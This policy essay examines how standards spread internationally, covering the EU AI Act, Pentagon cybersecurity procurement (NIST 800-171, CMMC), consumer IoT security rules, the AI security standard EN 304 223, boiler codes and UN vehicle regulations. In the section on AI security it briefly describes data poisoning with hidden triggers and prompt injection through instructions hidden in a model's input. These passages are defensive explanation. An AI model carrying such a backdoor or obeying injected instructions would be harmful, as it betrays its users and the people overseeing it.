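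Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard tested the consequences of borrowing law in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), using data from 49 countries. They separated countries that had developed their legal systems largely at home from those that had received them from abroad. They then asked whether each receiving country had adapted the imported law to local conditions, or had a population that already knew its basic principles, for instance because settlers had brought it with them. To measure how well legal institutions worked, they combined ratings of the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts.

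How a country received its law predicted these ratings better than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Institutions were more effective in countries that had adapted the law or were already familiar with it than in countries that had simply received it. The paper also reports that how a country received its law had a strong indirect effect on national income.

The study is limited because it compares transplants that mostly date from the nineteenth century or earlier with ratings from the late twentieth, and much else happened in between. Countries with large settler populations also differed from other colonies in wealth and politics. Even so, the finding conflicts with the argument from network benefits, which favors leaving a standard unchanged. A legislature can reduce the conflict by keeping the technical text intact and adapting the law around it,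 such as who enforces the standard and what happens to firms that ignore it.

### Will the EU AI Act spread?

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2022 before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the EU's proposed AI Act. They expected firms to sell EU-compliant versions abroad mainly for "high-risk" systems, which they estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought this likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, whose markets are more regional. Much depended on whether compliance required a change early in development ("early forking"), because a firm that wanted two versions would then have to maintain two sets of technology.

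Siegmann and Anderljung also identified four routes by which other governments might copy the EU AI Act. Governments might think it a good model, the EU might promote it in international bodies, the EU might tie it to trade, or firms that already complied might make adoption cheaper. They thought copying more likely in China than in the United States.

Almada doubts that the EU AI Act will travel as far as the GDPR did. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply its rules. Governments that want digital sovereignty may avoid the EU's model, and companies that find the rules burdensome may lobby against them. The act may also not be the strictest option, since the EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights and other countries can go further. Crum adds that AI applications, unlike social networks, are easy to divide by market, and that the act sets procedures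 and leaves many standards for later. Other governments therefore have little finished text to copy.

Early evidence favours those who doubt the Brussels Effect. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru, Canada and Brazil as the EU's main followers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the 19 others legally required developers to evaluate their models.

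A de facto effect on frontier models is still possible, but the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is divided. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full EU paperwork only to European customers. The paperwork costs little compared with training the model, so the rules' effect is limited to Europe. Others argue that the safety measures in the GPAI Code apply to the model itself and that customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the Code will follow it worldwide.

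Each argument can be right about different duties. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, users everywhere get the same refusals, but a report to the Commission changes nothing for users in other countries. A filter that runs alongside the model could also apply everywhere, but a company could switch it off outside Europe.

ITIF objects less to the forecast than to the result. It regards the spread of EU rules as coercion that leaves poorer countries with costs they cannot afford and laws they had no part in writing. Small firms in those countries struggle to comply, while established Western firms already have the staff and products to do so. In Brazil, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from none to 17 in 2021, compared with four domestic firms. ITIF also complains that the EU does not reward countries that copy its rules. By its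 count, only two of the 16 adequacy decisions in force had gone to the Global South, to Argentina and Uruguay, while Kenya, India and South Africa had adopted GDPR-style laws without receiving one.

The strongest part of ITIF's case is its evidence about regulators' capacity, while its figures on economic damage are weaker. It reports that data restrictions cut output in South Africa by 9.1 per cent and in Indonesia by 7.8 per cent between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018, so copying it can hardly have caused those losses. Other figures, such as an average 8.1 per cent fall in profits, come from European firms. ITIF's case against the AI Act rests largely on analogy with the GDPR.

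In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) report similar worries about enforcement capacity and fit from critics who do not share ITIF's general hostility to regulation. Their remedy is to include poorer countries in writing the rules, whereas ITIF wants lighter rules and regional cooperation. According to ITIF, South Africa and India have already declined to copy the AI Act and are looking to existing laws and sector-specific rules.

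## How does government purchasing make guidance binding on foreign suppliers?

A government can make a standard binding on a foreign supplier by writing it into the purchase contract. The supplier can refuse, but then it loses the sale. This requires no law in the supplier's country, whereas Kenyan companies owed GDPR-style duties at home only after Kenya's parliament passed a law. The best-documented case of a standard imposed by contract is an American computer security publication that machine shops in Canada and Europe now have to follow.

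### From guidance to contract term

In June 2015, NIST published Special Publication 800-171, its guidance on how organisations outside the federal government should protect controlled unclassified information. This information is not secret, but a law or policy requires agencies to safeguard it. Drawings of an aircraft part are a typical example. Revision 2, from February 2020, contains 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in, keeping audit logs and escorting visitors. NIST cannot impose these requirements on companies.

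The US Defense Department can make NIST's security guidelines binding on its suppliers through their contracts. In August 2015 it rewrote a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to require contractors holding sensitive unclassified defense information to meet the requirements of NIST Special Publication 800-171. They had until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

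The clause refers to whichever edition is in effect when the department invites bids, so a new edition would bind new contracts without any rulemaking. In May 2024, days before NIST published Revision 3, the department prevented this by issuing a memorandum that told contractors to stay on Revision 2, which turned the undated reference into a dated one. The memorandum was a class deviation, which Summit 7's *The End of SPRS Scores* describes as a formal, temporary authorisation to depart from the procurement regulations. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) keeps Revision 2 as the baseline.

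### How the duty reaches a foreign subcontractor

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Suppose the department buys landing gear from a company in Texas, which orders brackets from a 25-person machine shop in Quebec and sends it the drawings. The Texas company must copy the security clause into the order, changing only the names of the parties. If the Quebec shop passes the drawings to a heat-treatment firm in Ontario, it must copy the clause again. SecurityWeek notes that the duty covers subcontractors of any size. The department omits the clause when it buys only off-the-shelf products.

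The Quebec shop owes the duty to the Texas company and has no contract with the US government. The company can cancel the order or sue for breach, and a court would treat the suit as an ordinary commercial dispute. No Canadian official has to approve the American requirements.

The clause applies only to suppliers that handle protected information, so its reach depends on American officials labelling that information correctly, which they often fail to do. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that contractors named the government's inconsistent marking as a main practical problem. A cautious contractor that cannot tell whether a drawing needs protection has reason to put the clause in every supplier's contract.

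### How a supplier's score works

Since November 2020 the department has required contractors to score themselves against 800-171 and post the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap endangers the information. It can lose five points on each of 44 requirements, three on each of 14 and one on each of 51. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, without which a company cannot produce a score. The deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

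Suppose the Quebec shop has a security plan and meets 104 of the 110 requirements. It loses these points for the other six:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Staff log in with a password only | 5 |
| The shop keeps no audit logs | 5 |
| Nobody scans the network for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| The encryption software lacks the required government validation | 3 |
| Screens do not lock automatically | 1 |
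| Nobody has tested the plan for responding to an incident | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** |

The Quebec shop's score is 90. Under the certification rules that the department added later, a company needs at least 88 for conditional status, but the shop still would not qualify. This is because a company can postpone only certain one-point requirements and, if it already uses encryption, the encryption requirement. The shop would have to fix the first three gaps, which would raise its score to 105. It would then have 180 days to close the rest.

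### Why the department wanted outside checks

A company that reports a low score risks losing work, and for years the department rarely checked. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, including basic ones on passwords and logins. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. The next year, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company corrected its entry only in June 2023, after federal investigators had subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million to settle the case. In June 2026 another contractor, Logzone, paid about $500,000 after a Defense Department audit contradicted its nearly perfect score, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

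Both cases arose under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to obtain money. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* puts the civil penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim. These penalties are probably less of a threat to a foreign subcontractor with no American assets, which makes checking it before the contract more valuable.

The department began work on such a check in 2019, under the name Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements for ordinary contract information. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements of 800-171. Level 3, for the most sensitive work, adds 24 from a companion NIST publication. A contracting officer must look up a bidder's status in the database and may not award the contract to a bidder that lacks one. Prime contractors must confirm that a subcontractor has a current status before placing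 an order with it. They cannot see other companies' entries, so they have to ask the subcontractor for proof.

The programme rule came out in October 2024 and the contracting rule in September 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The department planned to phase in the requirements over three years:

| Date | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
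|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Companies assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 10 November 2026 | Outside assessors certify companies at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 10 November 2027 | Government assessors check companies at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 10 November 2028 | Certification clause goes into all contracts involving protected information, except for off-the-shelf products | Date unchanged |

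The Department of War (2026) suspended the second step on 13 July 2026, before it took effect, and announced a review, citing "paralyzing costs". On 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts. Kiteworks reads the September order as delaying the universal requirement by two years. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* disagrees, and the July order already contained the 2028 date.

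A company at Level 2 now assesses itself every three years and confirms its compliance annually, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. The government can still inspect selected companies, and its findings override the companies' own.

The department had practical reasons for stopping. The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 outside assessors when experts thought thousands were necessary. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued that a certificate records a company's security on one day while threats keep changing. Davies said more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the review supported the pause.

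The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that self-assessment had already failed and that nothing can replace an outside check. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in this position, but the MORSECORP and Logzone cases support it. Davies's point is a reason to check more often, but not a reason to accept a company's own word.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the review had produced short- and medium-term proposals by late October. Meanwhile, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents either held Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most companies.

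The suspension also shows how easily a government can loosen a standard that it imposed through purchasing. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that the July change came by memorandum, and the underlying regulations did not change. The department used its discretion to bind a shop in Quebec without a treaty, and it can use that discretion to drop the outside check without consulting anyone there.

### Canada's version

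In March 2025, Canada launched its own defence certification, the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification, to protect government information and keep Canadian companies eligible for allied defence work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adapted 800-171 rather than write a new standard, and published the result as ITSP.10.171. It replaces the American category of protected information with a Canadian one, "specified information", and otherwise stays close to the original.

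The structure also follows the American one. At Level 1, companies assess themselves each year against 13 requirements. At Level 2, certification bodies accredited by the Standards Council of Canada assess them, and at Level 3 the Department of National Defence does. Canada planned to bring in the levels in stages, as the United States had.

However, Canada started later and adapted Revision 3, while the American contracts still require Revision 2. Revision 3 has 97 requirements instead of 110, but it is no lighter, because NIST merged many of the old requirements and added new ones, including a plan for managing risks from a company's own suppliers. Many of the requirements also have blanks for a government agency or the company to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. Two countries could therefore adopt Revision 3 word for word and still require different things.

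If the Quebec shop sells to both governments, it can protect both sets of drawings with the same computers and most of the same measures, but it must document them twice. The American score is based on the 110 items of Revision 2, so an assessment against the Canadian text does not produce one. Canada requires a supplier-risk plan that Revision 2 does not. The United States requires validated encryption, whereas in Revision 3 the type of encryption is one of the blanks. Canada has sought mutual recognition with the American programme, but the CMMC rule does not exempt foreign companies or give them a general right to use a certificate from home.

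The gap may close. In April 2025 the Defense Department published the values it would put in the blanks of Revision 3, which suggests that it expects to move to that edition eventually. Until it does, Canadian companies have to work with two editions of the standard, even though Canada adopted it partly to spare them duplicate work.

### Rules for buying AI

No government has yet used its contracts to make a safety standard binding on frontier AI suppliers, as the Pentagon did for cybersecurity with NIST SP 800-171. American agencies buy AI under two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects and keep people in charge of them. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directs agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and favour American AI. It also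 bars vendors from training on non-public government data without consent. Neither memorandum requires vendors to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Contracts for large language models must require the vendor to meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, proposed a clause that would require American AI systems and let agencies use them for any lawful purpose. These terms concern data, politics and origin, not whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. That subject falls under separate arrangements for federal access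 to models before release.

Congress has moved closer to applying the Pentagon's model to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering, poisoned training data and theft. The department is to draw on NIST's security publications, build on existing programmes such as CMMC, and put the requirements into its contract rules. Seven months later, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

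In the EU, a network of public buyers supported by the Commission has published model contract clauses for AI, most recently in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a shorter one for other systems. A city that attaches the full version to a contract obliges its supplier to manage risks, keep logs and technical documents, allow human oversight and accept audits. These duties closely follow the AI Act, but a buyer can impose them by contract regardless of the act's deadlines. Buyers choose whether to use the clauses, which then bind whoever supplies the system. If a Dutch software company builds a benefits-screening tool on an American model, the city's terms bind the American developer only if the Dutch company can negotiate matching terms with it.

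Public purchasing accounts for about 15 per cent of EU GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. The September 2026 proposal would replace the existing rules with a single regulation and introduce a European preference, but the announcement does not mention AI.

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 appear mostly in non-binding guidance. California's governor ordered the state to base its purchasing guidelines for generative AI on the NIST framework and other texts. In November 2024, the British government consulted on a self-assessment questionnaire for companies. The questionnaire drew on both documents, and the government planned to use it in public procurement. A supplier that falls short of such guidance breaches a contract only if the buyer has written the guidance into it.

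### Are governments big enough customers?

*AI Governance through Markets*, by Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), lists procurement alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as ways to govern AI through financial incentives. Such mechanisms are self-enforcing, since a seller that ignores the buyer's terms loses money. However, the Pentagon's influence over suppliers depends on how much it buys, since a company that makes landing gear for American fighter jets has few other customers for it.

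Frontier developers have many customers besides the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so its contract would have provided roughly 1.5 per cent of that revenue if the full amount had been paid in one year. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar. They evidently valued the government as a customer for reasons other than its immediate payments.

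Some still expect procurement to work through its indirect effects. Private buyers can copy the government's terms, and a change to the model itself reaches every customer. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI risk disclosures to spread as the software bill of materials did. This machine-readable list of a program's components spread without a treaty, through an American executive order of 2021 and the purchasing rules that followed. The precedent is weaker than the paper suggests, because the Office of Management and Budget let each agency decide whether to demand the list and, in January 2026, withdrew the wider software-security requirements to which it belonged.

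Developers can also make a separate product for the government, so that the government's terms need not affect other customers. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse fewer requests involving classified material.

Governments do not always use their purchasing power to promote safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic chose to risk its government business, but a supplier that depends on government orders, such as a maker of landing gear, could hardly afford to do so.

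Public buyers therefore seem too small to set safety limits for frontier models on their own. They have more influence over companies that build products on those models, because many of these companies depend on public contracts. American purchasing rules also bind foreign AI developers less than the defence clause binds foreign machine shops, because a preference for American AI mostly shuts foreign developers out. Security is the most likely exception. If the Pentagon carries out section 1513, it could require developers to protect their models against theft, and a developer that stores one model for all its customers would find it hard to protect only the government's copy.

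## What happened when cybersecurity codes of practice became law abroad?

The Pentagon required its contractors to meet all 110 requirements of a NIST publication. Governments that wrote security rules for household devices borrowed much less of the standard they worked from, but their rules cover almost every manufacturer that sells such devices to the public, including foreign ones.

### From a British code to a European standard

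In 2016 attackers took over huge numbers of home routers and internet cameras, many still using their factory passwords, and used them to flood other computers with traffic. The attack, known as Mirai, left much of the internet unreachable on the US East Coast.

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* appeared two years later, on 14 October 2018. It was voluntary and had 13 guidelines for everyday objects that connect to the internet (the "Internet of Things", or IoT), such as baby monitors and door locks. The government put three guidelines first because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. These were to stop using universal default passwords, give the public a contact for reporting security flaws, and keep software updated. The other ten covered topics including encryption, personal data and closing unused connections. A practitioner's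 blog post, *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, called none of it ground-breaking and much of it easy to implement.

ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020) keeps the 13 headings, adds a section on data protection and divides everything into 68 provisions. Pandza and Meister (2020), who presented the standard for ETSI, counted 33 requirements and 35 recommendations. A manufacturer that skips a recommendation must record its reasons.

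ETSI made parts of the code stricter. The code used only "should" for encrypting data in transit, limiting exposure to attack and letting owners delete their data, whereas the standard has at least one requirement on each. Its sections on software integrity, resilience to outages, monitoring of device data and easy installation contain only recommendations. ETSI expected later editions to turn more recommendations into requirements.

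### What became binding

The UK passed an act on connected products in December 2022. The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024, set out three duties under it. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one. The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say when people who report one will hear back. It must also publish the date until which it will supply security updates, and it may not shorten that period later.

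Even these three guidelines were weakened when they became law. Under the code, manufacturers were supposed to act on reported flaws in good time and keep software updated. The regulations require neither and set no minimum period for updates. Only the password rule concerns the device itself, while the other two require manufacturers to publish information. A baby monitor that sends unencrypted video over the internet would fail EN 303 645 but could satisfy all three British duties, although it might still violate data protection law.

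A manufacturer can comply with the regulations directly, or it can meet certain provisions of EN 303 645 and the law will treat it as having complied. This is stronger than the EU's presumption of conformity, which a regulator can rebut. The regulations name four of the standard's 68 provisions and refer to the June 2020 edition. ETSI (2024) has since released a newer edition, but the British reference has not changed.

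Australia registered its rules on 4 March 2025 and began applying them a year later. The Australian Department of Home Affairs says they closely follow the British regulations and the first three principles of EN 303 645. They exclude smartphones, which the British law covers. *From wrist to risk*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, notes that the government can order a product off the market and that the rules also apply to overseas manufacturers. Australia's national standards body had adopted all of EN 303 645 word for word in November 2023, but only as a voluntary standard.

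Singapore launched a cybersecurity label with four levels for internet-connected devices in 2020. Under the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025), Level 1 covers passwords, reporting of flaws and software updates. Level 2 covers every mandatory requirement of EN 303 645. Level 3 adds secure development practices and an automated scan of the software, and at Level 4 a laboratory tries to break into the device.

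Singapore's label is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which must reach Level 1. According to the testing company Nemko, the country's security rules for new routers took effect on 13 April 2021, three years before the British law. They also required routers to check incoming data and switch off vulnerable services, requirements that correspond to two more of the British guidelines.

| Rule | In force | Guidelines made binding, at least in part (of 13) | Requirements of EN 303 645 (of 33) |
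|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Wi-Fi routers | April 2021 | At least 5 | Up to 13 |
| UK, connected devices | April 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| Australia, smart devices | March 2026 | 3 | About 4 |
| Singapore, Wi-Fi routers (planned) | By end of 2027 | At least 9 | All 33 |

### Why most of the list stayed voluntary

Governments mostly kept the three guidelines that the British code had put first. Australia made its own assessment, and according to Sorena, a compliance guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre ranked the same three as the most important technical controls. Sorena also cites a British estimate that they would cut the probability of attacks on smart devices by 20 to 70 per cent. That estimate comes from a model, and its range is too wide to show whether three guidelines were enough.

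Ease of checking probably mattered too. An inspector can buy two cameras, compare their passwords and read the manufacturer's website. Deciding whether a device "minimises" its exposure to attack requires laboratory testing and some judgement. ETSI intended other standards, with fully testable requirements, to complement EN 303 645. In a 2021 presentation, Pandza judged EN 303 645 unsuitable as a harmonised standard under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which covers wireless products. Parts of the standard therefore gained legal force in Britain and Australia without giving manufacturers a presumption of conformity under that directive. At least one guideline needed no new law because it concerned compliance with data protection law.

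Singapore has since decided that the short list is not enough for routers. MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, calls Level 1 insufficient against attacks on encryption, authentication and stored data. It mentions a 2025 operation that found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. The ministry does not say how many of them met Level 1, so some may have been older than the rules.

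Singapore's government plans to require Level 2 by the end of 2027, and the regulator, IMDA, has already rewritten its router specification. *Security Requirements for Residential Gateways* (2026) makes Level 2 binding by naming a document from the labelling scheme, which draws on EN 303 645. The specification names the document without a version number, so the Cyber Security Agency may be able to change the router rules by revising it.

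Partial adoption was therefore a first step in Singapore. The label helped, because manufacturers had been using Level 2 voluntarily for years before the government made it compulsory for routers. The UK and Australia have no such levels in their rules and would have to write new duties to go further. Their experience also suggests that the items at the top of a voluntary code are the most likely to become law, so the order matters a great deal.

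### Recognising each other's labels

Governments could accept each other's checks more easily because their rules had a common source. Singapore's and Japan's labelling schemes draw on a European standard that grew out of a British code. Since December 2025, British law has treated a device with a valid Singaporean label, or Japan's basic label, as meeting all three duties. The regulations refer to a particular version of each scheme's documents.

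The minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the change to MPs by saying that both schemes rest on EN 303 645, so testing again would add nothing (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)*, 2025). When asked about the benefits, he said small firms had welcomed the change, but he had no figure to give.

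Singapore and Japan are more cautious with each other. Their agreement took effect on 1 June 2026, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* describes the two schemes as "not directly equivalent". A manufacturer with a Singaporean label must send extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements. A manufacturer with a Japanese label must send extra evidence on one provision, about encryption for software updates, and on several more if the product is a home gateway. Both countries started from EN 303 645 but chose different parts of it. Britain could easily accept both labels because its own law requires so little.

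Singapore has also made agreements with Germany, South Korea and the UK, each at a different level of its label. But the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* explains that a company cannot use a Singaporean label it gained through a foreign one to get a label in a third country. Singapore's agreement with Finland ended on 1 August 2025 because Finland had closed its labelling scheme. In October 2025 the UK, Singapore and seven other countries launched a Global Cyber Security Labelling Initiative to widen acceptance of such labels.

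### The same route for AI

The UK's AI security guidance has also gone from a voluntary code to a European standard. The UK published its code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI issued a specification based on it, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. The process took 11 months, compared with 20 for the connected devices code. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

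The specification has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. Developers must, for example, evaluate threats, track and protect their assets, and make sure humans can take responsibility for a system. The European standard keeps the 13 principles and spreads them over five stages, from design to end of life. It covers threats that ordinary software does not face, according to ETSI (2026). One is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples in a model's training data. The standard covers generative AI but not systems that academics build only for research.

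The standard is about protecting AI systems from attackers. It doesn't limit a model's capabilities, so a country that adopted all of it would still have no rule on, say, models helping with biological weapons. It is closest to the frontier AI norms on protecting models from theft and tampering.

All three AI documents are voluntary. Estonia's standards body, EVS, adopts European standards as other national bodies in Europe do, and its catalogue shows whether a standard supports any EU law. The entry for EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), lists none, which suggests that following the standard brings no presumption of conformity. The catalogue does not cover contracts or laws outside the EU, so a public buyer or a foreign regulator could still rely on the standard. EN 304 223 is still new, but EN 303 645 supported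 both Finland's and Singapore's labels within a year of its publication.

### Which conditions carry over

Legislators could easily draw a short list from EN 303 645 because the British code had ranked its guidelines. The AI principles are ordered by the stages of a system's life, from design to disposal, which is useful to engineers but doesn't help legislators choose which three to adopt.

Checking devices also took little time and effort. In Singapore a manufacturer can reach Level 1 or 2 by declaring that it complies and sending evidence, which an approved laboratory reviews without testing the device. The software scan at Level 3 takes about three to five working days. ETSI (2021) published a common test specification so that laboratories would assess products in the same way. An assessor can also check some AI security measures quickly, but judging whether a company has evaluated its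 threats properly requires looking at its internal work. A laboratory can try to trick a model with hidden instructions, but if that attack fails, a different one may still succeed.

Thousands of companies make connected devices, and a government cannot negotiate with each of them. Many export, so meeting a single standard saves them money. Singapore alone had labelled 870 products by February 2026. Companies that build products on AI models are in a similar position, and EN 304 223 covers them. Frontier developers are few enough for a government to deal with directly, so a general standard is less necessary for them.

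The harm from insecure devices was easy to see, and the Mirai botnet had exploited default passwords, which a law could ban. Data poisoning is harder to notice because a poisoned model can behave normally until it meets the attacker's trigger. Instructions hidden in a model's input are easy to demonstrate, but no single measure stops them the way a unique password stops an attacker from guessing "admin". The device code also collected measures that good engineers already used, whereas security practices for AI models are still developing.

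EN 304 223 followed the same institutional route as the device standard, and AI applications, like devices, have many producers. If a government makes part of EN 304 223 binding, the precedent suggests that it will start with duties to publish information, because an official can check those by reading a website.

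## What does product safety show about keeping referenced standards current?

Britain's rules on connected devices still refer to an old edition of EN 303 645. Regulators of boilers, cars and machinery have faced the same problem for much longer and have handled it in very different ways.

### The boiler code

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. Boiler explosions were common, and most states had no rules on how to build a boiler. Massachusetts passed a law in 1907, Ohio followed in 1911, and other states and cities began to write their own rules. A boiler that was legal in one state could then be illegal in another.

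The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform boiler code, and the first edition came out in 1915. The code had no legal force of its own. States and cities adopted it one at a time, and today nearly every US state and every Canadian province requires boilers or pressure vessels to meet it. The provinces mostly do this indirectly, by adopting a Canadian standard, CSA B51, that refers to the ASME code.

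ASME now publishes a new edition every two years. Some jurisdictions accept the latest edition automatically, while others name one edition and replace it on no fixed schedule. As a result, the edition in force varies among jurisdictions that use the same code.

A change in 1999 shows why that matters. ASME raised the code's limit on stress in the walls of ordinary pressure vessels from a quarter of the steel's tensile strength to 1/3.5 of it. The minimum wall thickness of a cylinder is t = PR / (SE − 0.6P), where P is the pressure, R the inner radius, S the permitted stress and E a factor for weld quality. For a common steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 pounds per square inch, the change raised S from 17,500 to 20,000. A vessel made of that steel, with a radius of 30 inches, a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch and perfect welds (E = 1), therefore needs a wall about 0.45 inches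 thick instead of 0.52.

A manufacturer who used the thinner wall could not sell the vessel where the law still required an earlier edition. One who kept the thicker wall for every customer paid for about a seventh more steel than competitors did. In Canada, each province registers pressure vessel designs itself, so a supplier selling across the country needed a registration from every province, and two provinces could be using different editions.

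### One amendment for every country

The UN vehicle regulations avoid this problem by treaty. Under a 1958 agreement administered by a UN commission in Geneva, governments jointly write regulations on vehicles and their parts, and each country chooses which ones to apply. For example, a manufacturer submits a headlamp to one country's authority, which has it tested and approves the type. Every other country that applies the same regulation must accept the approval without testing the headlamp again.

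Amendments take effect in all these countries at the same time. Government representatives adopt a change by a four-fifths majority, and the UN notifies the countries that apply the regulation. The change takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It usually includes transition dates, after which countries no longer have to accept new approvals under the old version. A country that disagrees with a change can stop applying the regulation with a year's notice.

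For a national legislature, this works much like an undated reference, since the rule changes without a new domestic vote. The constitutional objection is weaker, however, because governments rather than a private committee vote on each amendment. The design also limits membership. The EU, Britain, Japan and Australia have joined the 1958 agreement, but the United States, Canada and China have not. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so accepting foreign approvals would mean changing the whole system.

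The regulation closest to AI is UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which took effect in January 2021. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while the driver does something else. It sets requirements for the car's behaviour and lets the manufacturer choose the software. Some requirements are as exact as the mesh test for cribs. For example, when another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This threshold leaves just enough distance to match the other car's speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

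Track tests cannot cover everything that happens on a motorway, so the authority also audits how the manufacturer identified hazards and managed safety during development. Regulation No. 156, adopted at the same time, covers software changes after approval. The manufacturer needs an audited process for updates and must go back to the authority if an update affects an approved feature.

The first version of Regulation No. 157 limited the system to 60 kilometres per hour. In June 2022, governments agreed to raise the limit to 130 and allow automatic lane changes. That amendment took effect in January 2023, two years after the original. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under the regulation from the German authority in December 2021. Other countries that apply the regulation must accept such an approval of the car, but their own traffic laws determine whether a driver may look away from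 the road.

For frontier AI, a few measured tests, an audit and a rule on updates are a more plausible approach than the boiler code. But the governments that took this approach to cars were regulating a narrow task, driving in a lane, and had a good idea of what a careful human driver would do. No comparable benchmark exists for an AI model that can write software, give medical advice and help plan a laboratory experiment.

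### When the law stays behind

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a rule on workplace compressed-air tanks that contains an extremely outdated reference. Section 1910.169 of its general industry standards requires new tanks to follow the 1968 edition of ASME's boiler code, which is 57 years older than the current 2025 edition.

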